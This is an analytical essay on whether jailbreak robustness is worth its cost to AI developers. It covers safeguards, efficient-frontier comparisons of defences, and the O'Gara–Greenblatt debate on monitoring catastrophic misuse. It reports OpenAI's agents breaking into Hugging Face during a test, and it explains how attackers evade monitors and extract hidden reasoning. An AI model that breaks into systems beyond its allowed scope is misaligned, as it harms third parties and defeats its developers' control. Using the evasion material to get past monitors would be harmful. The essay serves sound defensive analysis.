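# When jailbreak robustness is worth its cost to AI developers

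## Jailbreaks, defences and the efficient frontier

A large language model is a program that responds to text with text. A few companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, build the most capable models and offer them to the public through apps and programming interfaces (APIs). A model that can tutor a chemistry student may also be able to help someone poison people. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are any measures against misuse, from training a model to decline certain requests to banning users who keep making them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what those safeguards are meant to block.

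Nobody knows how to stop jailbreaks completely. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post announcing one defence, noted that researchers had described such attacks more than ten years earlier and that, to Anthropic's knowledge, no deep-learning model in production was yet fully robust. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies reported that his team at the UK AI Security Institute had broken every model it had tried. Jailbreak robustness is therefore a matter of degree, measured by how much effort, skill and money an attacker needs to get past a system's safeguards. Developers can increase it, but doing so takes computing power and staff time, limits product features and frustrates users.

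### Why universal jailbreaks worry developers most

Many jailbreaks that people post online produce one offensive or forbidden answer. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful requests. Davies compares it to a recipe that an attacker can keep using to get accurate harmful information.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind Anthropic's post, explains the worry about universal jailbreaks by considering what a novice would need to carry out a dangerous scientific procedure. Novices cannot check the science themselves, so they need reliably correct answers. They also need help with most of the steps, in more specific detail than a textbook gives. Unlike a single lucky answer, a universal jailbreak supplies all of this.

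Suppose a novice needs help with 20 steps of a procedure, and a patchwork of small jailbreaks gives each answer an 80% chance of being complete and correct. If the chances are independent and the novice cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, all 20 answers will be right about 1% of the time. If each answer instead has a 99% chance, all 20 will be right about 82% of the time.

Jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable, but developers can take less comfort in this as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models. The small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while the stronger Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking setting, lost 7.7%. An attacker who finds a good universal jailbreak for a strong model therefore gets most of that model's capability.

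Researchers define a "universal" jailbreak differently. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison of commercial models, applies the word to any jailbreak that succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one domain of misuse. Sharma and colleagues asked their testers for one technique that would extract detailed answers to ten set questions. A developer's claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak therefore means little unless readers know which test the developer used.

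The seriousness of a jailbreak also depends on more than its breadth. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about a model it had released that June, separates minor jailbreaks, which unblock requests that were probably harmless, from narrow harmful ones and universal ones. In a draft severity scale for cybersecurity, Anthropic scores a jailbreak on its breadth, how easily attackers can find it, how much work they need to turn it into an attack, and how far it takes them beyond the tools they already have. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond those tools gets the lowest rating, however broad it is.

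### Where a safeguard can act

A developer can intervene at several points between collecting the training data and answering a customer.

- Training data. The developer can remove dangerous material before the model learns from it, which leaves less for a jailbreak to release. The same material may be useful to legitimate scientists, and a model with web search may be able to look it up again.
- Refusal training. The developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. This adds almost nothing to the running cost, but it is weak alone: in one of Anthropic's automated tests, a Claude model without other protection blocked only 14% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts.
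- Safety classifiers. A smaller model reads the user's input, the main model's output or both, and blocks the exchange if it looks harmful.
- Account monitoring and bans. Staff and software look through past traffic for patterns of abuse and close the accounts responsible. This comes too late to prevent the first bad answer, though it can shorten the useful life of a jailbreak.
- Identity checks. The developer finds out who a customer is and gives verified people capabilities that it blocks for everyone else, an arrangement called trusted access. In 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms: Fable 5, for general use, blocks high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 lifts the relevant safeguards for a small number of partners.

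Large developers use several of these safeguards at once, so an attacker who gets past a classifier may still lose their account an hour later. The value of any one safeguard therefore depends on which others are already running.

### What a defence costs

Compute overhead is the easiest drawback of a safeguard to measure. It is the extra computation the safeguard needs, as a share of the computation used to run the model, and it varies widely. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), checking all traffic with a second model of comparable ability could double the cost of running the system. A probe, which is a tiny classifier that runs on internal activations the main model has already computed, adds very little. Sharma and colleagues put the overhead of their Constitutional Classifiers, which check both inputs and outputs, at 23.7%.

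A check that takes little compute can still add latency. Users of chatbots and coding tools see the answer appear word by word, and they would lose this if a classifier waited for the full text. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained their output classifier to score the answer continuously as the model writes it.

A false refusal is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. Sharma and colleagues measured an increase of 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 38,000 extra refusals a day on a service with 10 million requests a day. Some false refusals are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on requests it knows are probably benign, as a "safety margin", and made that margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. To limit the disruption, it handed blocked requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's own estimate is that this happens in under 5% of sessions, according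 to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*.

Safeguards can also take away a feature that customers value. Ted Sanders, in *All of Ted Sanders's Comments + Replies*, a page of his Alignment Forum posts, urged Anthropic to switch off prefilling, an API feature that lets a developer write the opening words of the model's reply. He argued that attackers were exploiting it and that OpenAI had disabled it in its own API even though customers loved the control it gave them.

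Safeguards also require staff. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards by moving people from various teams. Their previous work slowed or stopped, a loss that does not appear on any invoice.

Keeping records to spot abuse reduces privacy. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, and conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers". Forrester warned corporate buyers in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* that safety monitoring now comes with potential government visibility.

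Finally, legitimate researchers lose access. Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission, and their requests look much like a criminal's. Anthropic expects to block such work on Fable 5 until it has better ways of giving access only to people it can trust.

### Dominated defences and the efficient frontier

Two defences usually differ on more than one measure. One defence dominates another when it does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. The efficient frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, is the set of defences that no available alternative dominates.

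The table compares three invented defences. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful output. Lower is better in every column.

| Defence | Attack success rate | False refusals | Compute overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 20% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Classifier | 5% | 0.4% | 25% |
| Repeated check | 8% | 1.0% | 60% |

The classifier beats the repeated check in every column, so the repeated check is a dominated defence and no developer has a reason to run it, whatever its priorities. The probe and the classifier are both on the frontier because the classifier stops more attacks, while the probe annoys fewer users and costs less to run.

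Choosing between the probe and the classifier requires putting a price on each column of the table. Suppose the service handles a million harmless requests a day at a running cost of $10,000, faces 100 jailbreak attempts a day, and loses $1 of goodwill with each false refusal. The probe then costs $1,100 a day and lets 20 attacks through, while the classifier costs $6,500 and lets 5 through. The classifier therefore stops 15 more attacks for an extra $5,400, or $360 each. A developer should use the classifier if it puts the expected harm of a successful attack above $360, and the probe if it puts it lower. The repeated check costs $16,000 and lets 8 attacks through, so the classifier is better than the repeated check however much harm an attack does.

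Compute has a market price, and a company can estimate how much it loses by irritating a customer. The expected harm of a successful attack is much harder to estimate. If one successful attack in a million led to a disaster costing $1 billion, the average harm per successful attack would be $1,000 and the classifier would be well worth its cost, but at one in 10 million the average would be $100 and the classifier would not be worth it. Most of this harm would fall on people other than the developer, so a company that counts only its own losses will put a lower value on preventing attacks than a government would.

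Some existing defences are dominated. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, scores 16 defences on attack success, accuracy and false refusals. Two of them, Prompt Guard and Robust Aligned, let no attacks through but refused every harmless request. Goal Prioritization also let no attacks through and refused only 17.6% of harmless requests, so it dominates both. Comparing the scores row by row leaves only three defences on the frontier: Goal Prioritization, SafeProbing (2.0% attack success, 6.4% false refusals) and Self Eval (3.5% and 5.2%). But Self Eval was also the slowest in the survey's timings. Counting latency or compute as a further measure could return some of the other defences to the frontier. It would certainly put running no defence there, since that adds no latency or compute.

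A defence may also be on the frontier for one model or test but not for another. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 defences on six open models. PriorityGoal, which appears to be Goal Prioritization under another name, ranked first on a DeepSeek model. On a Llama model, however, it let through 25.6% of unsafe requests, compared with 7.5% when no defence was used.

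The choice of attack measure matters just as much. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 11 attacks against models that read images, and counted a defence as beaten on a request if any of the attacks worked. Success rates by this measure were about four times the average for a single attack. For one defence, a stronger setting lowered the average success rate from 23.5% to 22.0% but raised the any-attack rate from 81% to 83%, so which setting looks better depends on the measure. No configuration in their main comparison held any-attack success to 40% or less while keeping false refusals under 70%. The harmless requests in that test were chosen to provoke refusals, so ordinary users would see fewer of them, but the result shows that a developer can find every configuration on a frontier unfit to ship.

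### Efficiency and priority

People often confuse two questions when they argue about a defence. The first is whether it is efficient, or whether something else would provide as much robustness at lower cost. The second is whether the developer's next engineer or dollar should go towards more robustness rather than protecting the model from theft, other safety research or a better product.

Sanders's proposal to switch off prefilling shows why it helps to separate whether a defence is efficient from whether extra robustness is worth having. A critic could call the measure inefficient because, if classifiers already catch the attacks that use prefilling, removing the feature takes something from customers and gains little. Test results could change that critic's mind. They would not persuade someone who accepts that the measure is efficient but thinks the extra robustness is not worth what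 customers lose.

Redwood Research studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their developers. Its essay *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* makes much the same distinction for AI safety in general. Better techniques push the frontier out, so that a given sacrifice of usefulness yields more safety. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor system that made this kind of gain by cutting both false refusals and compute. With a bigger safety budget, the developer gives up more usefulness, using whatever techniques it has. Anthropic made a decision about its safety budget when it moved staff to its cyber safeguards.

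According to the essay, this way of thinking works only when a developer picks whatever reduces risk most per unit of cost. A developer under pressure from regulators, staff or the public has reason to pick whatever satisfies them, which may be a different measure. Jailbreaks attract such pressure. In June 2026, for example, a US government order over a reported jailbreak led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for all users.

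People who agree completely about which defences are efficient could still hold any of three main positions on how much priority robustness deserves. Some think it matters directly, because models are becoming capable enough for a universal jailbreak to help someone cause mass harm. Others think developers and governments can manage misuse without robust models, by controlling who gets dangerous capabilities, catching people who misuse them and strengthening society's other protections. A third group values robustness work mainly as practice, because the methods and habits developers learn from defending against jailbreaks may later help with harder problems, such as AI systems that try to get around safeguards on their own initiative.

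## The case for making robustness a priority in itself

Several writers on AI safety had argued by 2023 that robustness would matter for scalable oversight, the use of AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems. In *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse*, posted on the online forum LessWrong on 11 December 2023, Aidan O'Gara gave the more direct reason that people could use the models themselves to cause a catastrophe. "Adversarial robustness" is the older and broader term for resistance to inputs designed to make a system fail. For language models, jailbreaks are the main example of such inputs.

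### From dangerous models to fallible monitors

O'Gara assumed that the most dangerous capabilities would be in closed models, which developers run on their own computers, and that malicious people would be able to send queries to those models. Robustness helps little with an open model, because anyone who downloads it can retrain it to stop refusing.

O'Gara considered biological terrorism the most compelling threat. Students of Kevin Esvelt at MIT had used a jailbreak to get an hour of advice about potential pandemic pathogens from chatbots. O'Gara conceded that such advice might be no more useful than a textbook or a search engine. He was more worried about future models, because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told Congress there was a substantial risk that models would supply all the missing steps within two or three years.

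The safeguards of 2023 did not reliably stop jailbreaks, and a developer whose model resisted one attack had little assurance that it would resist another. One published attack worked on GPT-4 in 46.9% of attempts and on Claude 2 in only 2.1%, while another worked on GPT-4 in 42.5% and on Claude 2 in 61.0%.

O'Gara did not expect a quick fix either. Researchers had written thousands of papers on the problem over a decade, mostly about image classifiers. On a simple test with ten image categories, the best models still failed on three images in ten, even when the attacker could make only limited changes. Redwood Research had tried to train a classifier to catch every description of an injury in machine-written stories. A member of the team later took about 40 minutes to write a gruesome example that the classifier rated as almost certainly harmless.

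He still thought partial progress was worth having. Few people can invent a new jailbreak, and many cannot carry out an attack more complex than a handwritten prompt. A developer that runs its own model can also watch for suspicious activity, ban users and adapt its defences.

In the comments, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed combining automated monitors with identity checks, human review and bans, a plan he later published as *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. O'Gara liked the plan but pointed out that it still relied on software to choose which conversations people should read. If attackers can fool the software, the developer either misses more misuse or pays people to read more conversations. Robustness would therefore help any plan that uses automated monitoring.

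Developers' plans support his argument. In October 2024 Anthropic described four layers of protection it planned for more dangerous models. An attacker who can fool classifiers weakens every layer except access controls, since even the procedure for patching new jailbreaks relies partly on classifiers to detect them.

### The cost of replacing the monitor with people

To show how much work an automated monitor saves, O'Gara estimated what it would cost to have people read everything. He assumed that a subscriber to ChatGPT Plus, which cost $20 a month, sends 10 queries a day, and that a reviewer needs 15 seconds for each. The monthly cost per user is the number of queries, times the hours needed for each, times the hourly wage:

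300 × (15 ÷ 3,600) × $5 = $6.25

The table extends his calculation to cases where a classifier clears most queries and people read only the rest.

| Share of queries that people read | Wage of $5 an hour | Wage of $10 an hour | Wage of $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $6.25 | $12.50 | $18.75 |
| 20% | $1.25 | $2.50 | $3.75 |
| 1% | $0.06 | $0.13 | $0.19 |

At $15 an hour, reading everything would leave the developer $1.25 of each subscription to run the model and pay for everything else.

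O'Gara also considered a service as large as Google Search, which handled about 3 trillion searches a year. At one cent per search, human review would cost $30 billion, or about two-thirds of the roughly $44 billion profit he estimated Search made. One cent is a low estimate, because it buys only about seven seconds of a reviewer's time at $5 an hour. At the 15 seconds he allowed for a chatbot query, review would cost $62.5 billion, more than the entire profit.

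The realistic comparison is between a good monitor and a worse one, since no large developer was proposing to read everything. Suppose a classifier lets people read only 1% of queries, at a cost of six cents per user, and attackers then learn to disguise half of their requests to get past it. The developer can either accept missing half of the misuse or have people read more queries. If they have to read 20% of all queries to catch as much as before, the cost rises to $1.25 per user, or 20 times as much.

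Greenblatt answered that a monitor can miss most dangerous queries and still stop someone who needs to make many of them. O'Gara accepted that Claude 2 could probably meet that standard, but worried that doing so would become harder as attackers found new methods and as models began to accept images, which are harder to defend than text. By the end of the exchange, both agreed that more robustness would help considerably, but they disagreed about whether developers could manage without it.

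### When one request runs for hours

Several of O'Gara's figures date from 2023. He assumed that a person would type short questions and that a reviewer could judge each one at a glance. A model working as an agent may now spend hours on a single request, writing and running code. If the record of one job is 60,000 words long, a reviewer who reads 250 words a minute will need four hours to read it. At O'Gara's lowest wage of $5 an hour, reviewing that single request would cost $20, the price of the whole subscription. A reviewer who could follow the code would charge far more.

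Human review is also too slow for agents. Someone who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot still has to act on it, which gives the developer some time to notice. An agent can do the damage itself before a reviewer can intervene, so the developer needs software that can interrupt it. OpenAI added monitoring of this kind to Astra, its 2026 flagship model, to stop activity that might be unauthorised.

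Such monitoring takes substantial compute. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. The breach happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the overhead falls on development, and OpenAI does not plan to pass it directly to customers. The figure gives some idea of how much compute software needs to follow long tasks, though it does not measure the cost of policing customers. At least the cost of automated monitoring grows roughly in line with the work the model does, while the wages in the example above would soon exceed the price of the product.

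Agents strengthen O'Gara's point that developers cannot rely on people as a backup. They are weaker evidence of how robust the software must be, because a long task also gives a monitor many chances to detect a problem.

### Robustness as a condition of release

A developer may need robustness to sell a model at all. For example, it may have promised not to release a model that could help people build biological weapons until its safeguards are good enough. A better safeguard then prevents some harm and also brings the model's income, and any benefits to honest users, sooner. If the model would earn $100 million a month, a classifier that allows the developer to release it a week earlier is worth about $23 million, not counting the value of any attacks it prevents.

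Developers have made roughly this kind of promise. In its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits to not deploying a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. OpenAI defines "High" capabilities as those that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capabilities as those that could open unprecedented new ones. A model with Critical capability also needs adequate safeguards during development.

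OpenAI applied these rules to Astra in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI responded in part by testing the robustness of its safeguards more heavily. In September it concluded that the safeguards were good enough for release, but it planned to restrict access to the model's most advanced cyber capabilities. Robustness was therefore only part of what made the release acceptable to OpenAI.

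Outsiders can't easily tell how much robustness this standard requires. A critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called it "super vague" and said that "sufficiently minimizing" a risk could describe the right response to any dangerous capability. OpenAI has not tied the phrase to an attack success rate, and its own leaders decide when the company has met the standard. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026 but still used the old phrase when it cleared Astra in September.

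Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more specific. Its current version, 3.4, distinguishes between two levels of danger from chemical and biological weapons:

- Known types of weapon. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. It also promises trusted access, continued testing, and bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks.
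- Novel weapons. If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop them, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong, covering a wider range of uses. It recommends that the industry go further, to the point where even well-funded and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak models reliably.

Anthropic does not promise to meet its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic quoted a requirement to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its model.

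This change weakens the argument from release. A company that sets its own conditions can also relax them, and will be most tempted to when a rival is about to overtake it. The promise to match the first Constitutional Classifiers is easier to check than OpenAI's phrase, but it fixes the minimum at the 2025 level while attackers keep improving.

Google DeepMind has a similar requirement. Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one of its danger thresholds can become generally available only after an internal governance body accepts a written case that the safeguards are adequate. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, also lists as a common element a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the right safeguards are ready.

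Anthropic's policy was still at version 3.4 in mid-November 2026, but the company had become better at testing its safeguards. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic aimed to find jailbreaks internally at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme combined. It declared the goal complete on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic wanted this ability partly to prepare for state-backed attackers with large teams. However, Anthropic made the comparison itself, and finding more jailbreaks is useful only if the company can then block them.

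### Whether value is enough to make it a priority

O'Gara shows that robustness improves almost every plan against misuse. But better identity checks or protection against theft could do the same, so this does not show that a developer should assign its next engineer to robustness.

Theft matters here because someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it without the developer's classifiers and train away its refusals. A determined attacker will take the easiest route, whether that is jailbreaking the model, stealing it or using a less protected one from another company. Once jailbreaking is no longer the easiest route, further robustness mostly leads attackers to switch to the others. O'Gara made a related point in the comments, telling Greenblatt that a general argument about misuse would need to address stolen weights.

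Anthropic had to divide its staff between such problems in late 2026. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. The delay was meant to give it time to protect its weights and improve the model's alignment with human values. Safeguards, alignment, security and monitoring all gained people. Dozens of staff had already moved, mainly from teams that build and run the models. A developer can therefore find staff for robustness work by delaying its products rather than by cutting other safety work, but the people it assigns to robustness are still unavailable for other safety projects.

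Some of those other jobs deal with harm that involves no jailbreak. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone tricking them into it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend, as a separate threat. For misalignment that Anthropic knows about or that appears only in certain contexts, the report considers customers' use of the models less likely to lead to a catastrophe than Anthropic's own use. Better defences against customers would do little to reduce the risk from Anthropic's own use. There is some overlap, however, since OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

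The benefits of robustness also depend on O'Gara's assumption about closed models. According to Mathur, Amodei estimated the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. If a model with similar capabilities and weak safeguards becomes available a year later, robustness will have delayed misuse by a year. That delay could be very valuable if governments and companies use it to strengthen defences against pandemics or repair vulnerable software, but much less so if they do not.

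Developers can try to lengthen the gap. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes how someone can train a second model on a leading model's answers to copy some of its capabilities without its safeguards. The hidden reasoning that a model writes before it answers is especially useful for this. In OpenAI's own tests, attacks designed to extract that reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. This large gain in robustness against one kind of attack helps preserve the lead that O'Gara's argument depends on, but it does not stop people from training on the ordinary answers that every customer can see.

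A developer could apply a stricter test than whether robustness has value. Anderljung and Hazell argue in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that restrictions on what a model will do are most justified when misuse would be especially harmful, when other measures are not enough on their own, and when the restriction can target misuse without blocking much legitimate use. Otherwise they prefer measures that act later, such as limiting the damage or punishing the culprit, because these interfere less with honest users. Biological weapons fit the first condition well, since closing the user's account afterward would not undo a pandemic. Greenblatt's plan casts doubt on whether the second is met. The third depends on how many harmless requests the safeguard refuses. Most jailbreaks that produce something merely offensive fail the first condition, so the case for robustness supports spending heavily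 on a few subjects rather than on everything a model might be asked.

When Greenblatt doubted that many people should choose to work on misuse, O'Gara replied that the field was about to grow, and that the few research directions then in favour could not absorb everyone who would want to join. Work that a dozen researchers would rightly skip could still belong in a field of 10,000. O'Gara never claimed that robustness was the best use of any particular person's time, and he suggested that it should take up no more than 5% or 10% of research by people focused on AI safety. That would be 500 to 1,000 people in the larger field and about one person in the small group.

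This is a sensible answer for a research field, but it gives a developer less guidance. A company that sells access to a dangerous model is responsible for its own safeguards, however many academics study the problem. It also has a commercial reason to pay for them. Greenblatt noted in the comments under O'Gara's post that a serious case of misuse could threaten the company's business. An independent researcher might reasonably leave jailbreaks to the companies because they have this incentive.

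## The case for managing misuse without robust models

Greenblatt set out his plan in full in January 2024, in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. It builds on his point that an attacker needs many answers, while the developer only has to catch the attacker once. The plan covers models served through an API, and he meant it to work even if they were no harder to jailbreak than GPT-4 or Claude 2.

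### The plan for biology

Greenblatt had in mind a small team that wants to build a biological weapon but has no leading experts. Without a model, the team gets stuck. With one, it gets many hours of advice that human experts would refuse to give. He guessed that this would take at least hundreds of queries and possibly thousands, though he noted that he was not a biosecurity expert. A developer would respond in six steps:

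1. Remove dangerous data. The developer takes biology out of the training data, especially virology and synthetic biology, and checks that the finished model knows little about it. If no customer needs help with biology, the developer can stop here.
2. Serve biology separately. Otherwise, the developer trains a copy of the model on the missing material and offers it through its own endpoint, the address to which customers send queries. Greenblatt suggested charging about five times the normal price, to discourage casual use and pay for the remaining steps.
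3. Verify users. Customers prove who they are, for example with a passport. This makes it hard to hold several accounts and lets the authorities find an offender.
4. Score queries with several monitors. The monitors would have different underlying models and training data. Some would read only the question or only the answer, and others a paraphrase or an incomplete text, so that a trick that fools one is less likely to fool the rest.
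5. Have people review the most suspicious queries. Experts would read perhaps the top 1%, along with some that the developer picks at random.
6. Ban and report offenders. A user who seeks help with bioterrorism loses access permanently, and the developer refers them to the FBI. An attempted jailbreak is enough for a ban.

The developer would also train the model to refuse questions about bioterrorism, but Greenblatt did not consider this essential.

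Bans also stop attackers from practising. People usually find jailbreaks by trial and error, and an immediate refusal shows them which attempts failed. Under this plan, someone who fools the model but not the monitors gets an answer and is later banned without warning. Greenblatt also considered refusing moderately suspicious queries or passing them to a weaker model. A developer could do this for the most suspicious 2% of queries even if its experts had time to read only 0.2%. But he acknowledged that this would let attackers practise.

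Before relying on these measures, the developer would have several red teams (groups that attack a system to test it) try to beat them. Each team would include experts in biology and in language models who knew the defence's general design. The defence would pass if every team was very likely to be caught by the time it had made around 50 varied bioterrorism queries.

### How a weak monitor catches a persistent user

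Suppose the monitors catch each harmful query with probability *p*, and an attacker needs *n* queries. If each catch is independent of the others, the chance of catching the attacker at least once is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

In Greenblatt's example, the attacker needs 100 queries and the monitors catch only 5% of them. The developer still catches the attacker with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

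He assumed that the monitors would achieve this while flagging only 0.1% of harmless queries. On a service that handles 100,000 biology queries a day, experts would have to read about 100. At ten minutes each, that would take two or three people, whereas reading every query would take thousands.

Those experts cannot ban everyone the monitors flag, because an honest researcher who makes 1,000 queries has a 63% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. They must recognise the real cases. If they wrongly clear half of the harmful queries they see, the effective rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of catching the attacker falls to 92%.

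Identity checks are just as important to the result. If a banned user can open a new account, someone who needs 100 answers will lose about five accounts but still get most of the answers.

### Where the calculation fails

A 0.6% chance that one attacker gets through is small, but there may be many attackers. With 200 independent attackers, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.994^200, or about 70%.

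Greenblatt anticipated this and proposed that if more than three FBI investigations into users of the model were open at once, the developer should either shut down the biology endpoint or make its monitoring substantially more reliable, for example by paying for more human review. If attackers come one at a time, the fourth investigation will open after about four of them, and the chance that any has succeeded by then is only about 2%. If the monitors then caught 10% of harmful queries rather than 5%, the chance that any of 200 attackers succeeds would fall from 70% to about 0.5%.

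This is a good reply as long as the attackers arrive gradually and the developer catches the early ones. It is much weaker if some attackers know how to avoid detection. Suppose there is an even chance that an attacker holds a technique that cuts detection from 5% to 0.1% per query. The developer then catches attackers who lack the technique 99.4% of the time, but those who have it only 9.5% of the time:

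0.5 × 99.4% + 0.5 × 9.5% ≈ 54%

A developer could easily miss this problem. The average detection rate across all attackers' queries in this example is 2.55%, and a developer who put that figure into the original formula would expect to catch 92% of attackers. Tighter review would also come too late, because about three other attackers would already have succeeded by the fourth investigation, and the investigations would mostly concern people who lacked the technique.

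A universal jailbreak that also fooled the monitors would have this effect. Greenblatt's varied monitors and his rule against practice are meant to make such a jailbreak hard to find, and red teams are meant to test whether they do. If each query had a 5% chance of being caught, the developer would have a 92% chance of catching a red team that made 50 queries, but only a 5% chance if the team had such a jailbreak. This difference makes the test informative, but only if the red team is at least as good as attackers at finding these jailbreaks.

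The argument also depends on how many answers an attacker needs. Greenblatt raised the possibility that as few as one to 30 queries could be dangerous if the model gave a few very good answers, such as a strong overall idea or a pointer to the ideal source. He doubted that this would help a bioterrorist much, but acknowledged that the disagreement might depend on it. The table shows how the number of queries changes the result.

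| Harmful queries needed | Chance of catching the user at 5% per query | Chance at 0.1% per query | Rate per query needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 10 | 40% | 1% | 37% |
| 30 | 79% | 3% | 14% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 0.5% |

In the one-query case, a developer needs a monitor that almost never misses, which is the robustness Greenblatt hoped to do without. This case also becomes more likely as models improve. A novice needs help through many steps from a model that is no better than a human expert, but a model that is better than any expert might solve a broad problem in a single reply.

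### Why cybercrime tolerates more leaks

Because thousands of people already hack for a living, Greenblatt expected models to make cybercrime worse mainly by reducing the cost of labour, which would take a huge number of queries. He estimated that a developer could keep the damage below $100 million by limiting criminals to 100,000 queries. That is $1,000 per query, so a criminal who got 100 queries past the monitors would do about $100,000 of damage. In the biology example, 100 queries are enough for a catastrophe.

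The developer has fewer options here, so it is fortunate that a leakier defence is acceptable. It cannot remove programming from the training data, and it may be unable to demand a passport from every customer of its main product. Greenblatt proposed running cheap monitors on every query and more expensive ones on suspicious queries and a random sample. People would read perhaps the most suspicious 0.01%. Even if the developer could not reliably exclude offenders, it could estimate the total damage from the cases it found and introduce identity checks if the damage grew too large.

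Greenblatt was writing about models that answered questions, and his assumption is weaker for agents. OpenAI's definition of Critical capability includes a model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a high-level goal. One request to such a model could replace thousands of queries to an older one, and banning the user the next day would be too late to stop the attack.

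### How well data filtering works

Greenblatt thought that removing biology from the training data was feasible, and several groups have since tested similar ideas.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), some on unfiltered data and some on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The filter searched for suspicious terms, and some versions then ran a small classifier on the matching documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute. The strictest version removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set, with no apparent loss of unrelated abilities.

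The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning usually undoes other safeguards within a few hundred steps, but these models withstood 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text. However, the tests measured factual knowledge related to biological threats rather than the ability to help someone make a weapon.

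The filtered models could still answer well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. The researchers argue that a model that finds such passages through web search would offer little uplift, because an attacker could use the search engine directly. This is a fair point about a single fact, but it is less convincing for an agent that can find, compare and explain hundreds of papers.

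The same weakness could be useful to a developer that offers its model only through an API. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting the filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both harmless and harmful applications) only when it serves trusted users. This would serve much the same purpose as Greenblatt's separate biology model, but the developer wouldn't have to train a second model.

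Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Filtering the pretraining data reduced a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on harmless tests. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. The unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the experiment provides little evidence about stronger models.

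Chen and colleagues also found that a better classifier does not always filter training data better. The classifier that did best on synthetic test documents used a much larger model, but the score for dangerous knowledge rose slightly when they added it as a second check on real training data.

Filtering out individual tokens may work better than filtering out whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology. The effect grew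 with model size, which is encouraging, although commercial models are far larger than any in the experiment.

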